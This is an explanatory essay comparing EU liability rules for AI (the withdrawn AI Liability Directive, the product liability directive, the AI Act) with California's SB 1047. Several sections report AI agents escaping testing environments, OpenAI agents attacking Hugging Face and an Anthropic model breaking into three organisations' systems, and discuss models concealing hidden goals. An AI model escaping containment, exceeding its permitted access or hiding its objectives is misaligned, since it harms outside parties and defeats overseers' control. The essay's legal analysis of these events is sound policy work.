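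Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in one respect, giving developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

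## The European Union's approach, compared with SB 1047

SB 1047 combined safety rules and liability, but the European Union covers them in separate laws. Its AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks from their models and lets officials fine those that do not, while other laws determine who compensates an injured person. In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed two liability laws. One covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and the Commission withdrew the other in 2025.

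Both proposals were for directives. A directive sets out what the law in the EU's 27 member states must achieve, and each state passes its own statute to achieve it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies throughout the EU without national statutes.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The European Commission's failed proposal for an *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped people suing for negligence. They would still have had to show fault, but the Commission thought AI's complexity and opacity could make the rest of the case too expensive to prove.

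Suppose a patient dies after an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the family can show that the developer skipped a legally required safety test. The family would normally also have to explain how skipping the test led the model to behave as it did, which even the developer might not know. Under the directive, a judge would have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely, and the developer could have tried to disprove it. The family would still have had to prove that the break-in caused the death. For most AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

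A judge could also have ordered a developer to hand over evidence about a "high-risk" AI system. A person could have asked for this order before suing if their claim was plausible and the developer had refused to cooperate. If the developer disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the judge would have presumed that it had broken the duty in question. But the AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to systems with particular uses, such as hiring people or running a power grid, so an experimental agent that escapes from a hacking test would probably not have qualified.

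The executives' warnings played no part in the proposal, which came out two months before ChatGPT. The Commission's case for it was mainly economic. In a 2020 survey, 43% of the European companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle. The Commission estimated that clearer rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. American opponents of liability, by contrast, usually argue that it slows the technology down.

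The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for the stronger rule of strict liability for the operators of some AI systems. The Commission left that question, along with compulsory insurance, to a review that would have taken place five years after the directive took effect.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) updated the proposal's text to match the finished AI Act. In February 2025, however, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, so the review will not happen. Axel Voss, the German politician handling the proposal in Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Business groups were only partly right to argue that the other directive made this one unnecessary, because only the withdrawn directive would have covered all kinds of victims and damage.

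### Who can claim for defective AI

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. The new directive requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they took every reasonable care. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the developer's own servers, and AI developers as manufacturers. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

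Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. This makes the directive narrower than the strict liability that Weil wants, since the injured person has to show that the product was defective, not just that it caused harm. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

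Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The directive leaves out invasions of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss, so Hugging Face could recover nothing under it for an attack like the one in July 2026. It fits the suits over chatbots and suicide much better, although developers could point out that information is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's bad advice to that column. The claimant would reply that the directive names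 AI systems as products, and that a chatbot's purpose is to give answers.

The 1985 law let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products at €70 million, but the new directive forbids caps. American law, by contrast, caps the liability of nuclear operators. The directive does not require developers to buy insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved. It also provides no punitive damages, so a company that narrowly avoided a catastrophe would owe compensation only for the small accident that happened.

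American developers cannot avoid the directive by operating from the United States. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the EU.

### Proof, criminals and open models

A claimant with a plausible case can make the developer disclose evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. The judge can protect trade secrets. An obvious request is the risk assessment that the AI Act requires, which would be more informative about a particular model than any interview with the developer's chief executive.

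A judge must presume that a product was defective if:

- the developer withholds evidence that it should have disclosed;
- the product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when the science is too complicated for the claimant to prove a defect or the causal link to the harm. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The directive was written with AI in mind here, since it mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The developer can try to rebut each presumption. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help American plaintiffs in a similar way, but the developer could still win by proving that it had been careful, whereas in Europe it would have to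 disprove the defect or the link, or use one of the directive's defences.

Under EU law, a developer owes full compensation even if a criminal exploited the defect. This is better for victims than American law, under which a judge can rule that the developer had no duty to stop the criminal. A claimant in the EU must still show that the model was defective, and a model is not defective just because it helped a criminal.

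The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A student who publishes a model as a hobby is therefore not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the model into a product is. The exemption is less certain for a large company that gives away a model's weights, because a free product can still be commercial. A claimant could argue that the giveaway promotes the company's paid services.

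Anyone who substantially changes a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. A university that carelessly retrained a model and sold the result would therefore be liable for the defects it introduced, whereas Trout would hold the original developer liable.

### Whether a warning defeats the undiscoverable-defect defence

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers still controls it after release, so discoveries made during that time count too.

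The test is objective because it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the developer knew. A rival's published research therefore counts against a developer as much as its own does, and a developer gains little from keeping its executives quiet.

A general warning would not defeat the defence by itself. Amodei's 25% estimate does not identify a defect in any model, and the developer could say that knowing AI might go badly is different from being able to find the flaw that caused a particular accident. Some statements could support the defence. If a company has said for years that nobody can reliably detect hidden goals in a model, that is evidence that scientific knowledge was not enough to find them.

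Courts, however, have been reluctant to accept that kind of argument. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court heard a case about a child injured when a reusable mineral water bottle exploded. The court refused the defence because bottlers knew that hairline cracks could cause explosions, even though they had no way to find every cracked bottle. An English judge reasoned similarly in 2001 about blood carrying hepatitis C, which doctors knew about before they could test for it.

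Applied to AI, those cases suggest that a warning matters if it describes the same kind of failure that occurred in the accident. If one of Anthropic's models hurt somebody by concealing its objectives, the company would find it hard to call the danger undiscoverable, because it has warned investors about such concealment. Anthropic could reply that each model is different, and no court has yet decided how specific the earlier knowledge about an AI system must be.

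A developer also cannot avoid liability by pointing to its own warnings. Under the directive, listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. The test is the safety the public is entitled to expect, and warning of existential danger does not lower that standard.

Member states can abolish the defence for particular types of product if they have a good public interest reason. Finland and Luxembourg had no such defence under the 1985 law. A country worried about frontier AI could use this power to make developers bear risks that nobody understands, which would bring its law much closer to Weil's proposal.

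### Countries that have adopted the directive

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them into national law. Older models stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products.

Many countries were going to be late in adopting the directive. By about September 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. France, Ireland, Austria and four others had not published a draft, according to the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026). The delays matter because victims generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company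 until their own country has adopted it. Judges can interpret existing national law in light of the directive, but only as far as the national law's wording allows.

### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act deals with danger before anyone has suffered harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, which avoids one of the weaknesses Newsom found in SB 1047.

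The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties in a few lines, so in 2025 the Commission published a longer code of practice drafted by independent experts. Companies that sign it promise to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company first writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

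Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Musk's company X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market, without going to court first. The maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information,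 such as an assurance that a dangerous model is safe.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that 40 of its employees worked on AI safety.

The Act gives victims no right to damages. It may still help them indirectly, because a violation could count as breaking a mandatory safety rule under the product liability directive. Approved consumer organisations may also be able to seek an injunction against a violation that could harm consumers, without showing any loss of their own. The nonprofits in San Francisco, by contrast, had to count diverted staff time as a loss in order to sue. Nobody has tested this route against a frontier developer, which could object that the Act leaves supervision of its models to the Commission.

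### The dispute over escaped agents

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), and the Commission did not name the recipients.

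*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered inadequate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies in public, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that she had described the AI Office's requests to a panel of scientific advisers. Among other things, the office asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

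The Commission later confirmed through a spokesperson that it had sent requests to both companies and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December 2026 or January 2027.

The companies have a serious argument that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service.

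A Commission official said that the AI Office would not police testing, but that the AI Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a stronger argument that such accidents should be regulated than that the AI Act regulates them. The exemption depends on whether a model has gone on the market, not on where its effects are felt. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company had been testing a model that was already on the market. It could then argue that the escape showed the company had assessed that model's risks badly.

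The product liability directive has a similar gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the EU market or into service there. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would not have covered testing either. EU and California lawmakers wrote their main rules for released models, but the best evidence of loss of control in 2026 came from models that were still being tested.

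### The $600 million cyberattack in Europe

Suppose criminals use a released model to attack water companies in Germany instead of California, again causing $600 million of damage and injuring nobody. Suppose also that Germany has adopted the new directive and the developer earns $10 billion a year.

The water companies could not claim under the directive because it compensates only individuals. Householders could claim if the attack had ruined their boilers or flooded their homes. If they suffered $5 million of the damage, the developer would owe them at most that amount. They would have to show that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse to help with such an attack. That expectation seems reasonable if the developer had promised safeguards and competing models had refused.

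For the rest, the water companies would have to rely on ordinary German negligence law. German law lets people sue for damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect them, but no court has decided whether the AI Act's provisions on systemic risk count as such a statute. The withdrawn directive was intended to help claimants like these. If they had proved that the developer breached a duty designed to prevent such damage, a judge could have presumed that the breach influenced what the model did.

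The Commission could separately fine the developer up to $300 million, compared with a maximum of $20 million for a first violation under SB 1047. It would have to prove that the developer had broken the Act intentionally or negligently, but not that the violation had led to the attack. None of the money would go to the water companies, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages as well as a penalty.

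### Two histories of liability for AI

The table sets the vetoed bill beside the two European laws that survived.

| | SB 1047 | Product liability directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breaking a safety duty | A defect that causes harm | Breaking a safety duty |
| Fault | Usually a lack of reasonable care | Not needed | Intent or negligence, for a fine |
| Who may sue or enforce | The attorney general | Injured people | The Commission, and perhaps consumer groups |
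| Types of harm | Mass casualties, some damage of $500 million or more, and similar harm | Death, injury, and loss of private property or data | Large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society |
| Action before harm | Injunction | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum payment | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | Full compensation, without a cap | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
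| Developer's own statements | A signed statement of compliance could show what it knew | Specific warnings can weaken the undiscoverable-defect defence | Misleading answers to the Commission can lead to a fine |

In both the European Union and California, the proposal that would have done the most to tie liability to the special difficulties of AI failed, while rules about testing, documentation and incident reports survived. In both places, a company that suffers a cyberattack must still rely mainly on older law.

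California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The European Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive before it reached a final vote. By then, the EU had already adopted a product liability law that covers software without requiring fault, and an AI Act that requires developers to reduce systemic risks. In California, by contrast, courts already applied strict liability to some product defects but had not settled whether an AI model is a product. The veto also left the state without a statute requiring developers to reduce catastrophic risks, and SB 53 only required them to follow their own safety plans.

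The executives' warnings also had a more direct influence in California, where a legislative committee quoted the statement on extinction in defence of SB 1047. The European liability proposals aimed to help victims prove their cases and to give businesses the same rules in every EU country. Yet a developer's specific warning about its own model may help a claimant more in a European product case than in an American negligence case, because the European claimant does not also have to prove that the developer was careless.
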